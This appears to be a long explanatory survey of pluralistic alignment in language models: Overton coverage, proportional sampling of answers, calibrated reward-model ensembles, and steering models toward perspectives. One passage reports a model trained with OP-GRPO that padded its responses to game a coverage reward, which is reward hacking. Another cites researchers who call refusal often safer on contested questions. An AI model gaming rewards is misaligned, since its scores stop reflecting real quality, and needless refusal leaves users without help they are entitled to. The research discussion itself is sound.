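Some evidence suggests that ordinary training already makes models present more than one side. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared two versions of Llama 2, a small open model from Meta. The base version was trained only to predict text, while the chat version was also trained to be a helpful assistant. The researchers asked each version 434 controversial yes-or-no questions, five times each, and had GPT-4 classify the answers as "yes", "no", "both" or "other".

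The base version mostly answered yes or no, and its answer often changed from one attempt to the next. The chat version answered "both" much more often, was more consistent, and gave answers about eleven times as long. Lake and colleagues conclude that training moved variety from between answers to within each answer, and that most of the content lost was useless.

This counts against the claim that training on merged labels must produce one-sided assistants. Annotators who prefer detailed answers may reward two-sided ones without anyone planning it. But the chat version had been through several kinds of training, so the comparison can't show that preference labels caused the change. The base version also behaved much more like the chat version when the prompt included a few example answers, which suggests it already had the ability before assistant training.

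A model could also answer "both" every time and still have low coverage on OvertonBench. A "both" answer needs only two sides, while OvertonBench's political questions had almost ten viewpoints on average, and the people holding each viewpoint had to feel that the answer represented them.

Rarer views are particularly easy to miss. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) had models write many reviews of the same books and compared them with human readers' reviews. Some models covered nearly the full range of perspectives but still underrepresented the rarer ones.

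### Training a model to cover more views

*Modular Pluralism* (2024), an early system, assigned the views to separate models. It trained six small models on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media. Each one comments on the user's question, and a larger model combines the comments into a single answer. If a community is missing, developers can add a model for it without retraining the rest.

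The researchers tested it on everyday and moral situations, each with a list of relevant values, and used a language model to check which values the answers reflected. The system increased coverage of these values by 68.5% on average. Simply asking a model to reflect diverse values was less reliable and often produced a stock answer that went from "on one hand" to "on the other" to "therefore".

The result didn't carry over to health. In *VITAL*, Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on 1,649 health-related situations, such as refusing a vaccination. For all eight assistant-trained models they tried, simple prompting covered more values than the modular system. On average, answers covered 30% of the listed values with a prompt that asked for diverse views, 26% with no special prompt and 20% with the modular system. A modular system can only include views that one of its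 parts can express, and the small models in this one had learned from political news and social media, so they may have had little to add on medical questions.

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, instead trained a single model to give several views without being asked. Their method, OP-GRPO, starts with a dataset of situations that each have at least five reference views. For each situation, the model writes several responses, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score depends mainly on two rewards:

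- **Coverage** is the share of reference views that the response matches. A second model measures how similar two views are, and each view in the response can match only one reference view.
- **Uniqueness** is the share of the listed views that are distinct from one another.

Coverage is worth up to 1.5 points, uniqueness up to 0.3, and a consistent format up to 0.2. Fu and colleagues award the points in steps, but a smooth version with five reference views shows how the incentives work.

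| The response lists | Coverage | Uniqueness | Points before format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three reference views | 3/5 | 1 | 1.20 |
| The same three and a paraphrase of one | 3/5 | 3/4 | 1.13 |
| The same three and a fourth reference view | 4/5 | 1 | 1.50 |
| The same three and a view nobody holds | 3/5 | 1 | 1.20 |

Training rewards the model for adding a real view and penalizes it for repeating one. It doesn't penalize the model for adding an invented view, because neither reward measures whether a view is valid.

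Without the uniqueness reward, the model covered about as many reference views, but it repeated itself more and its responses kept growing during training. Fu and colleagues consider this a form of reward hacking, in which the model adds text to pick up extra matches. But giving uniqueness as much weight as coverage reduced the coverage score from 54.6 to 43.7 on situations with five reference views.

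The next table compares results on the researchers' own test set and on an adapted version of OvertonBench. The first column is a score out of 100 for how strongly the responses implied the reference views. The second is a language model's rating of coverage, from 0 to 1.

| System | Own test set | OvertonBench questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, asked for several views | 27.2 | 0.326 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained with OP-GRPO | 46.7 | 0.359 |
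| Qwen3-8B, asked for several views | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with OP-GRPO | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for several views | 39.2 | 0.441 |

On the researchers' own test set, a three-billion-parameter model easily beat GPT-5.4. On the OvertonBench questions, it did much worse than GPT-5.4, and the trained eight-billion-parameter model did slightly worse. Training therefore taught the small models something that carried over to OvertonBench, but much of their lead on the first test probably came from learning the dataset's particular views and phrasing. A language model wrote those views, and people then reviewed them. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the views may favour the values of majority groups.

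Training a model to present several views in one answer depends on the reference views rather than on vote shares. A preference label of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B shows that both responses have considerable support, but it doesn't capture views that neither response expressed. Developers therefore need to ask people what they think as well as which response they prefer.

### False balance and the limits of the window

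Presenting views side by side can make a weak claim look as credible as a strong one, a problem known as false balance. For example, Lake and colleagues included a question about whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark, for which "both" is not a good answer. For the VITAL situation "donating a kidney when i have only one", an answer should probably mention that the donor would have no kidneys left before it discusses autonomy or religious belief.

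The definitions offer some protection, since a question with a correct answer doesn't need a list of views. But an answer can qualify as reasonable just because many people agree with it. If 30% of people believe a medical claim, and the evidence against it is strong but not conclusive, the claim would belong in the window unless the developer had a separate rule to keep it out.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, though they note that language models struggle with this. Support is different from certainty, since 40% of people might believe a claim that has a 5% chance of being true. An assistant can use survey shares to report how popular a view is, but it needs evidence to judge whether the view is right.

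Separating facts from values also helps. If asked whether car-free streets reduce shops' sales, an assistant can report what studies have found, because the question is factual. A list of views makes more sense for a question of values, such as how to weigh quiet streets against convenient parking.

Developers still have to decide how much support a view needs to be included and how finely to divide opinion. In Wu and Bodhwani's illustration of the streets prompt, 50% of people want broad expansion, 30% want expansion with exemptions and 20% want to keep current access. If the minimum is 10%, the answer includes all three views. If it is 25%, the answer leaves out the people who oppose expansion. An answer limited to the two most popular views would also leave them out, unless the developer counted the two kinds of expansion as one view.

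Which views an answer should include also depends on who is surveyed. OvertonBench surveyed only people in the United States, and a view that is rare there may be common elsewhere. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works and found four that tested Overton pluralism against a clearly defined population. None of them defined a separate Overton window for a country or a social group.

Developers can also set the window by source quality. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes a version of the company's guidelines that called for "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources". This standard would exclude many popular errors, but someone has to decide which sources are reliable, and it could leave out a view that is common among the public but rare in print.

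Overton pluralism therefore reduces the indeterminacy problem without removing it. Developers don't have to choose one answer, but they still have to choose which population to represent, how much support a view needs to be included, and how to separate one view from another. These choices are easier to inspect than the hidden voting rule in ordinary training, because a critic can point to a missing view.

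### Length and usefulness

Sorensen and colleagues accept that listing several views requires long answers. At 40 words per viewpoint, an answer that covered all the groups on a typical political question in OvertonBench would be nearly 400 words long. That is slightly longer than the long answer to the necklace prompt, which the majority in that example liked less than the short one. An assistant that always lists every view therefore favors people who want more detail over people who want less.

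Weighted coverage suggests a compromise in which an answer presents the most common views and offers to describe the others. On the question about conversion therapy, two of the 13 groups contained 82% of the participants, so an answer could represent most people by covering just those two. Minority views would be less visible, but most users might prefer this to reading about all 13.

A list can also leave the user no closer to a decision. Stray and colleagues found high approval for balanced political responses, but people can approve of a response that didn't help them decide. Lake and colleagues and Fu and colleagues report gains in helpfulness, but they used language models as judges, so their results can't show whether a list helps people decide either.

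People asking for advice usually want more than a survey of opinion. An assistant can help them choose by saying when each view makes sense. For the necklace prompt, it could recommend gold if the recipient already wears gold and silver if the budget is tight. This keeps both answers and needs only a sentence or two.

The approach works less well when the user wants something done. When answering the game prompt, an assistant can explain why some people would help and others would refuse, but it must still either provide the ideas or withhold them.

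## Answering in proportion to the population

An assistant can also give one view at a time and vary which one. This is distributional pluralism, the most literal use of a distributional label. If the label is split 60/40 between views A and B, the assistant gives A in 60% of its replies and B in the rest.

### What proportional answers gain and lose

Suppose that users have the same preferences as the annotators, and that a reply suits a user only if it is the one they prefer. An assistant that always gives A suits 60% of users. An assistant that answers in proportion suits

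$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$$

or 52% of them.

| Rule | All users suited | A's supporters suited | B's supporters suited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give A | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Answer in proportion | 52% | 60% | 40% |
| Toss a fair coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With a 60/40 split, answering in proportion to the population lowers the share of users who get their preferred answer by eight percentage points, but the minority gets its preferred answer 40% of the time instead of never. For a majority of size $p$, the drop is $(1-p)(2p-1)$. It is largest for a 75/25 split, where the share falls from 75% to 62.5%.

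A developer who wants to suit as many users as possible should always give the majority's answer, and one who cares most about the worse-off side should choose between the two answers by tossing a coin. Answering in proportion to the population maximizes the product of everyone's chances of getting the answer they prefer, which economists call Nash welfare. The product is zero if even one person has no chance, so the rule makes sense for someone who thinks an assistant should always give everyone some chance.

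It also matters whether the same people keep ending up in the minority. Someone who is in the minority on every question gains from proportional answers. But suppose everyone is in the majority on 60% of questions and in the minority on the rest. Everyone is then worse off with proportional answers, which suit each person 52% of the time, than with the majority's answer every time, which suits each person 60% of the time.

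Users can sometimes ask again. On average, a supporter of B needs 2.5 attempts to get B, and a supporter of A needs 1.7 to get A. Asking again may be fine for story ideas, but someone who wants advice may not realize that another attempt would produce different advice.

Ordinary training produces proportional answers only by coincidence. In the earlier example with a penalty strength of $\lambda = 1$, the trained assistant matched the 60/40 vote because the reference policy gave A and B equally often. If the reference policy had given A 80% of the time, the trained assistant would give it about 86% of the time. With no penalty, the assistant always gives the majority's answer, however small the majority, so a tiny change in the votes can switch it from always giving A to always giving B. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) shows that the same happens under Nash learning as under RLHF.

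### Matching the votes with several reward models

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* proposes a way to aim for proportional answers using only anonymous vote shares. It replaces the single reward model with a small ensemble of reward models and gives each member a weight. The ensemble's predicted share for A is the total weight of the members that score A above B. If three of five equally weighted members score A higher, the predicted share is 60%.

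Let $\hat{p}$ be the predicted share for a pair of responses and $p^*$ the true share of annotators. The ensemble is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{p} - p^*)^2\right] \leq \varepsilon$$

where the average runs over prompts and over pairs of responses from the starting model. A value of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ corresponds to a typical error of about ten percentage points.

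A perfectly calibrated ensemble always exists, because it could include every annotator's reward function. But developers cannot observe those functions, and many different populations would produce the same votes. The researchers therefore accept any ensemble that matches the votes, even if its members don't correspond to real groups of people.

For one prompt with $m$ possible responses, a perfect ensemble needs at most $m(m-1)/2 + 1$ members, or 46 for ten responses. The paper proves that finding these members is NP-hard, even with exact vote shares. A fast method that always worked would also solve a large class of problems for which computer scientists believe no fast method exists.

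The difficulty is that vote shares constrain one another. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C and 80% prefer C to A. No population with consistent rankings could vote this way. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences, so the three shares can add up to at most 200%, but these add up to 240%.

These constraints are easy to check for three responses, but their number grows very quickly as responses are added. A fast way to find perfect ensembles would also give a fast way to recognize impossible sets of shares, and therefore to solve the minimum feedback arc set problem. In that standard NP-hard problem, the goal is to order items so that the order contradicts as few of the given arrows between them as possible.

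If developers can tolerate some error, a small ensemble is enough. Imagine choosing $k$ annotators at random and giving their reward functions equal weight. For each pair of responses, this amounts to polling $k$ people, and the expected squared error of the poll is

$$\frac{p^*(1-p^*)}{k} \leq \frac{1}{4k}$$

At least one possible panel must do as well as the average panel, so $k = \lceil 1/(4\varepsilon) \rceil$ reward functions suffice. That is 25 reward functions for a typical error of ten percentage points and 100 for five points, however many annotators or prompts there are. This argument proves that a small ensemble exists but doesn't provide a method for finding one.

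An ensemble can match the votes and still include an extreme reward function. The paper scores each reward function by how often it disagrees with a random annotator. An outlier is a function whose score exceeds some multiple of the lowest possible score, plus a margin. Developers can remove outliers by dropping the members furthest from the ensemble's predictions and rescaling the weights of the rest. The researchers prove a limit on how much this can worsen calibration.

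This guarantee is weak where people disagree most, because it only covers multiples of two or more. In the paper's MultiPref data, the majority's response got 63% of the votes on average. A reward function that always favored the majority's response would therefore disagree with 37% of votes, and one that always favored the minority's would disagree with 63%. That is less than twice 37%, so even the second function would not count as an outlier. Disagreeing often with the majority also doesn't make a view harmful, so developers would need a separate test for harmful views.

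The training procedure adds one reward model at a time. For a single 60/40 pair, it could go like this:

1. The first model trains on the vote shares and comes to prefer A. The ensemble now predicts 100% for A, which is 40 points too high.
2. The second model trains on the remaining error, which pushes it to prefer B.
3. The developer recalculates the weights, which become 0.6 and 0.4.
4. The developer adds more models until the error on unseen data stops falling.

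The researchers tried this with Llama-3-8B on four datasets, one of which used votes from existing reward models instead of people. Two to four reward models were enough to predict vote shares on unseen prompts better than any single model that always picks a side, and the gains tapered off at around six. The benchmark was demanding in one way, because the researchers assumed that the single model would pick the majority's side on every test pair. But it left out single models that don't pick a side, such as an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on distributional labels, which can predict a 60% vote share directly.

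The members of an ensemble may also differ in fairly superficial ways. Five of the reward models each selected a different answer as the best of 100 candidates for a question about whether the Bible is based on facts. All five answers were cautious and neutral, and they varied mainly in tone and emphasis. The candidates all came from one model, so the reward models couldn't select a view that was missing from its answers.

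Matching pairs also doesn't settle how often to give each answer when there are three or more. Suppose half of people rank A first, then B, then C, and the other half rank them in reverse. Every pair splits 50/50, and nobody ranks B first. If all six rankings were equally common, every pair would split the same way, but a third of people would rank B first. A perfectly calibrated ensemble could match either population, so the assistant might give B a third of the time or never. The researchers acknowledge this limit and suggest asking annotators to rank larger sets of responses.

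### Three uses for one ensemble

A developer can train a separate policy on each reward model. The paper describes three ways to deploy these policies, shown here for an ensemble of six.

| Mode | What the system does | Replies generated per request |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Asks every policy, then lists the replies or merges them | 6, plus 1 to merge them |
| Steerable | Uses the policy that best fits a preference the user has declared | 1 |
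| Distributional | Picks a policy at random, according to the weights | 1 |

The developer has to train and store six policies whichever mode is used. The balanced mode also costs at least six times as much to run as an ordinary assistant. The other two modes cost about the same as an ordinary assistant, apart from the added cost of choosing a policy.

These modes answer the claim that no behaviour follows from a distribution. Each gives a definite procedure, and the same labels support all three, but the labels don't determine which mode the developer should use. The researchers recommend the distributional mode for creative work such as stories and images, the steerable mode for personal assistants, and the balanced mode for open-ended advice. On highly contested questions, they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than mirroring the population. By that advice, an assistant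 should not argue for expansion in 60% of its replies to the streets prompt.

The deployment modes are also less well tested than the reward models. The researchers did not train the separate policies but approximated them by having each reward model choose among ready-made answers. Trained policies might not follow the weights exactly. If each policy gave its preferred response only 80% of the time, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would produce A in 56% of replies rather than 60%.

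### Problems with random answers

If a user asks the same question twice, an assistant that samples its answers in proportion to a 60/40 split in the population gives different answers 48% of the time. People with settled views don't do this. Proportional sampling turns disagreement between people into inconsistency within one assistant. Sorensen and colleagues consider this randomness undesirable where developers need tight control, such as in customer support.

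A developer could randomly draw an answer once for each user and give that user the same answer every time. Each user would get consistent replies, but 48% of users would always get the answer they don't want. This would split users between two assistants at random, causing the fragmentation that critics fear without the benefits of personalization.

Random refusals are also easy to get around. If an assistant refuses the game prompt 40% of the time, a user who tries three times has a 94% chance of getting help at least once.

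Common opinions can also be harmful or wrong. If 30% of people believe a false medical claim, a proportional assistant would assert it in 30% of its replies on the subject. Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting answers to a window of reasonable ones, as in Overton pluralism, but then developers again have to decide what is reasonable.

Another question is whose opinions a general assistant such as ChatGPT should reproduce. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) lists global users, local communities, experts and historically marginalized groups as candidates. The choice can change the target considerably. Suppose 80% of people favour expanding car-free streets in one country and 30% do in another, and the first country has nine times as many people. Counting every person equally gives a target of 75%, while counting the countries equally gives 55%. For many open-ended questions, nobody has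 collected any figures.

Even when developers agree on a population and a model matches its overall preferences exactly, the model can serve groups within it badly. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size. In one group 80% of people choose A, and in the other 20% do. A model that answers A 20% of the time for the first group and 80% for the second still answers A half the time overall, as the population does. The table compares this model with two others that also match the population. Distance is total variation distance, the share of a model's replies that would have to change to match the group.

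| Share of A in replies to each group | Distance overall | Distance in each group | Users suited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0 | 0 | 68% |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.3 | 50% |
| 20% and 80% | 0 | 0.6 | 32% |

The reversed model is an extreme case, because it would have to detect each user's group and then get that group's opinion backwards. Wu and Bodhwani present it only as a mathematical possibility. The middle row is more realistic, since it describes any assistant that samples in proportion to the whole population and ignores differences between groups.

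A small distance can also hide the loss of a minority view. In another of their examples, people choose three answers 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, while a model gives those answers 70%, 30% and 0% of the time. The distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten would choose.

### How closely trained models match human opinion

Close splits are common in surveys. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) examined GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions, and counted each question once for every country with data. In 56.8% of these question-country pairs, no answer had more than 60% support. A model that reproduced public opinion would therefore have to vary its answers often.

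Models trained only to predict text have some tendency to answer in proportion to the population, because their training rewards them for giving each continuation as often as it appears in the data. Sorensen and colleagues found in 2024 that further training usually made models' answers match people's less closely. They measured the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero for a perfect match, between models' answers and those of people in the United States. The distance rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma, but only from 0.40 to 0.42 for GPT-3.

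Work from 2026 finds narrowing in newer models too, and gives a better idea of where it happens. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) gave models short descriptions of World Values Survey respondents in 12 countries and asked them to predict the respondents' answers. The table shows the ratio of the predictions' standard deviation to that of the real answers.

| Model | Spread relative to people |
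|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained only to predict text | 1.22 |
| The same model after training on example answers | 0.59 |
| After preference training with DPO | 0.64 |
| After a final stage of reinforcement learning | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.87 |

The Llama model lost half its spread before preference training, which restored a little of it. At least for this model, replacing hard preference labels with distributional ones would not address the main cause of the narrowing.

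Some loss of spread is expected in this test, because a model that predicts each person's most likely answer will vary less than people do. The main results also came from models set to always give their top answer. But when the most accurate model, which Ziaei had also trained on survey answers, sampled from its full range of probabilities, its spread rose only from 0.50 to 0.51. This model kept 70–87% of the human spread for Western, industrialized countries but only 11% for Nigeria.

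More varied answers did not always match human answers much better. The original Llama model's answers varied more than people's did, and their overall distance from the human answers was only slightly smaller than GPT-5.4-mini's (0.52 versus 0.57).

The change goes beyond opinion surveys. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), Binz, Akata and colleagues tested models on data from 208,021 participants in psychological experiments. Training models as assistants made them worse at predicting what people did, and the effect grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to a still small 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The models' top predictions also became less accurate, which wouldn't have happened if the models had only become more decisive, so adding randomness would not fully restore the match. But a model that researchers had trained on human behaviour got better at predicting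 it, even on new tasks, so further training doesn't have to make models less human-like.

Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, found a similar loss of range in open-ended writing, including Harry Potter fan fiction. At the higher of two randomness settings, five small open models produced close matches for 50–55% of human responses on average. Equally large samples of human writing matched 88–89%. The models mostly missed the more unusual responses. The higher setting widened the models' range but also produced more text unlike anything people had written.

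Some narrowing is desirable. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, point out that an assistant should be more accurate and less toxic than the model it started from, which rules out some answers. Most of these survey tests also assign each reply to a single option, so they can't detect the shift that Lake and colleagues found, in which views that had been spread across separate replies appear together in one longer, two-sided answer.

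Assistants often contain more information about public opinion than their own answers suggest. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used 59 economic questions from a US survey to compare the answers models gave when playing survey participants with the shares the same models gave when asked to estimate public opinion. The figures are total variation distances from the real results.

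| Model | Distance of sampled answers | Distance of stated shares |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, trained only to predict text | 0.263 | 0.236 |
| Qwen3-14B, assistant | 0.458 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 32B, trained only to predict text | 0.274 | 0.223 |
| Olmo 32B, assistant | 0.427 | 0.185 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not tested | 0.142 |

Assistant training made the models' sampled answers worse but improved the shares they stated. The text-prediction models were not very good at sampling either. Their distance was about the same as the 0.271 that equal shares for all the options would have produced, although they did better on a measure that gives credit for near misses. The assistants also exaggerated the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans roughly twofold.

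A model's good estimate of public opinion is weak evidence of how the model itself will answer. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) had three models predict the opinions of national groups. On 37% of questions, the answer a model predicted would be most common differed from the answer it was itself most likely to give.

Developers could take advantage of this gap without training an ensemble. The assistant could estimate the shares, ordinary software could pick an answer at random in those proportions, and the assistant could then write it out. The replies would match the population only as closely as the estimate does. Claude Opus 4.6's distance of 0.142 means that about one reply in seven would have to change to match the survey, and the error could well be larger for populations that pollsters rarely study.

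## Letting someone choose the perspective

An assistant that samples its answers at random may not give the one a user wants, even though the user could often have said which one that was. Under steerable pluralism, someone specifies a perspective and the assistant answers faithfully from it. A city's press officer could ask for the case for car-free streets, and a drivers' association could ask the same assistant for the case against them.

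Sorensen and colleagues define steerable pluralism with a set of attributes $A$, which may be values, schools of thought or groups of people. Given a question $x$ and an attribute $a$, the model produces a response $\mathcal{M}(x, a)$. The model is steerably pluralistic with respect to $A$ if, for every attribute in the set, its response is consistent with that attribute or follows from it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, the attribute is prioritizing access for people with limited mobility. For the streets prompt, a model passes if it explains that priority and follows it coherently.

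Whether a model counts as steerable depends on the set of perspectives considered. A model might follow every mainstream party's position but fail with religious perspectives, so a developer who calls a model steerable needs to list the perspectives it can follow. Naming a perspective doesn't always determine the answer. An ethical theory may imply one verdict on a dilemma, but people who share a nationality usually disagree. When they do, the developer has to fall back on another behaviour, such as presenting several views.

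### One set of weights, many behaviours

A language model calculates the probability of each next word from all the text it has received so far. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same from one request to the next, while the text changes. Adding a perspective to the text therefore changes the answers without changing the model. Developers can also change the answers by adding a few weights.

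| Method | What the model receives | Example for the streets prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A role or goal | Answer as someone who puts disabled access first |
| Value description | A summary of what someone cares about | This person values quiet and clean air over convenience |
| Example judgments | Earlier choices by a person or group | The person's answers on parking fees and bus lanes |
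| Adapter | A small set of extra weights | An adapter trained on a residents' group's letters |

Only the adapter needs separate training for each perspective, and it is small. A common type leaves a matrix of weights $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it, giving $W + UV$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension of 8, $U$ and $V$ together contain about 66,000, or 0.4% as many. At that size, a developer can store around 250 adapters in the space of one extra model and load the right one for each request.

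Plural labels therefore don't require a separate model for each group, though some systems, such as Modular Pluralism, are built that way. Steering also answers part of the social worry about splintering. A supporter of car-free streets can ask the same assistant for the drivers' case, which would be harder if each camp had its own assistant. But many people may only ask for the view they already hold, and steering doesn't prevent that.

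Steering does require more informative labels. A steerable model has to learn which answer goes with which perspective, and vote shares alone don't record that. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) trains a predictor that takes a value perspective along with each item. Users could supply the perspective by writing a reason or picking values from a list. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) reuses HelpSteer2, one of the datasets in which annotators often disagreed, as a steering test. Each response has scores on several attributes, so a model can be asked for different trade-offs between them.

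### Learning from a person's earlier choices

Example judgments most closely match preference data, which contains a series of choices from each annotator. Suppose 60% of people usually prefer short answers, 40% usually prefer long ones, and everyone picks their usual type nine times in ten. Before a new person has made any choices, a well-calibrated model would use this split to predict a 42% chance that they pick the long answer. After they pick one long answer, the predicted chance rises to 79%, and after two, to 89%.

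Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, call this ability in-context steerability. They distinguish it from using examples to bring out something a model can already do, such as translating. To train it, they compiled Spectrum Suite, a dataset of more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. Many tasks contain one person's survey answers, chatbot preferences or judgments of subjective texts. Others contain interchangeable texts, such as poems in a given format, or random draws from a distribution.

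The training works as follows:

1. The developer picks a task, such as one respondent's survey answers, and puts a description of it at the start.
2. The questions and answers follow in random order.
3. The model predicts each answer from everything before it. Training penalizes its errors on the answers and ignores the descriptions and questions.
4. In a fifth of cases, the developer omits the description and doesn't count the first answer.
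5. The model goes through the data only once, which discourages it from memorizing particular answers.

With a description $z$, questions $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p(y_j \mid z, x_1, y_1, \dots, x_{j-1}, y_{j-1}, x_j)$$

When the model predicts a person's first answer, it has no evidence about that person, so it does best by giving each answer a probability that matches how often people choose it. On later answers, it does best by learning from that person's earlier choices.

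The researchers trained three open models on about 39,000 of these sequences, starting from versions that companies had trained only to predict text. They tested the trained models on data from separate sources. The table covers individual respondents to the World Values Survey. The models predicted each person's next answer using between one and 21 of that person's earlier answers. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

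| Model | Accuracy, text predictor | Accuracy, assistant | Accuracy, Spectrum Tuning | Error, text predictor | Error, assistant | Error, Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.1% | 40.4% | 42.6% | 1.5 | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.1% | 40.6% | 44.3% | 2.0 | 19.1 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6% | 39.4% | 41.7% | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.5 |

The gains in accuracy were small, and all the models were wrong more often than right. Across five multiple-choice tasks and three models, Spectrum Tuning matched the text predictors' accuracy in ten cases, beat it in three and fell short in two. It made a much bigger difference to confidence. The assistant version of Gemma gave people's real answers a probability of under 2% (geometric mean), compared with 26% after Spectrum Tuning. An assistant this confident in wrong guesses is hard to steer, and its confidence doesn't help in deciding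 when to ask the user.

Ordinary assistant training seems to cause some of this rigidity. It significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons on Spectrum Suite and raised it in seven. On tests of general ability, it raised accuracy in eight of 24 comparisons and lowered it in two. Assistants can still learn from examples, but they do it better when a question has one right answer. Spectrum Tuning reversed most of the damage. It reduced the assistant versions' average loss on the multiple-choice tasks from 2.62 times that of the main Spectrum-Tuned models to 1.08 times.

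It is less clear that data about human disagreement produced the improvement. Models trained on 3,900 sequences of ordinary capability tasks in the same format had as low a loss on the multiple-choice steering tasks as models trained on 3,900 sequences from Spectrum Suite. The Spectrum Suite data helped more with matching whole distributions, where it cut the average divergence from 0.111 to 0.086. So the format and the selective penalty may account for much of the steering result.

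Spectrum-Tuned models often missed specific requirements, such as a five-word limit, and generally did worse than the assistant versions on standard benchmarks. Sorensen and colleagues raise the possibility that the best chat performance is fundamentally in tension with this kind of flexibility. A provider might then need one model for each purpose, which is still far fewer than one for every group of users.

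### Whether the answer fits the perspective

Current assistants readily change their answers when someone gives them a perspective. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) tested seven commercial models on a 70-item political questionnaire, without a persona and under 12 ideological ones. The persona accounted for about 88% of the variation in economic positions and 93% in social ones, while the choice of model accounted for less than 3% of either. The persona figures are high partly because the researchers designed the personas to cover the whole political range. The low figure for the choice of model is more informative, because a model that did not adopt the personas would have raised it.

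*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on dilemmas between two values. One dilemma was about a government plan for total data surveillance to prevent terrorism, which sets security against self-direction. Each model argued as a stakeholder on one side, as a stakeholder on the other, and with no assigned role. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the model emphasized the value more when its role favored that value, and less when its role opposed it, than it did with no role. When two of the models were told to treat one value as supreme, they ranked it first in all 20 tests, even when they normally ranked it last.

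However, when the researchers asked for a critical view of each value, every model still described self-direction and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) in neutral or favourable terms. When they asked for a favourable view of power, the average answer was slightly negative. GPT-4o scored the answers, and its scores matched those of human raters about as closely as the raters' scores matched one another.

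A large change in the answers doesn't show that the new answers are faithful. Wu and Bodhwani propose measuring improvement against real people who hold the perspective:

$$\Delta_g = D(P_0, P_H^g) - D(P_g, P_H^g)$$

Here $P_H^g$ is the distribution of group $g$'s real answers, $P_0$ is the model's distribution without steering, and $P_g$ is its distribution when steered towards the group. $D$ measures the distance between two distributions. Suppose 30% of a drivers' association's members support more car-free streets, and an unsteered assistant argues for them 60% of the time. The table compares two steered versions of the assistant.

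| Steered answers that favour expansion | Change from default | Distance from members' views | $\Delta_g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 35 points | 5 points | 25 points |
| 0% | 60 points | 30 points | 0 |

The second version changes more but ends up as far from the members' views as it began, because it treats every driver as an opponent. Group labels make this kind of stereotyping more likely. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend including questions on which groups hardly differ, where a faithful model should barely change its answer.

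Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, found this kind of exaggeration in a study of 14,000 artificial respondents, each built from the profile of one real person in the European Social Survey. They compared each artificial respondent's answers to 15 attitude questions with the real person's answers. The correlation was 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. Because people with the same profile disagree, even the best possible prediction from these profiles would reach only about 0.44, and the models achieved roughly 60% of that.

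The models' answers came much closer to the average answer for each profile, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.55. The profile also accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers as in people's. Generating an answer again didn't restore the missing variety. A user who asks for the view of a rural conservative pensioner will therefore probably get a typical view, shaped too much by the profile. That may be good enough for hearing the main case for a position, but not for representing a particular person.

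Models do somewhat better with communities. *STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on contrasting Reddit communities. The best reached around 65% accuracy, compared with 81% for human experts on those communities.

Some perspectives are easier to reach than others. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that larger models covered more of the political range, though unevenly, and that more detailed personas did not help models with fewer than eight billion parameters. In *VALUEFLOW* (2026), when a model's answers already strongly endorsed a value, such as security, steering mostly lowered the endorsement, since there was little room to raise it.

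### Picking from a menu

An assistant could show several responses and let each user choose, so that users only have to recognize an answer they like rather than describe a perspective. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) work out how well this approach can perform.

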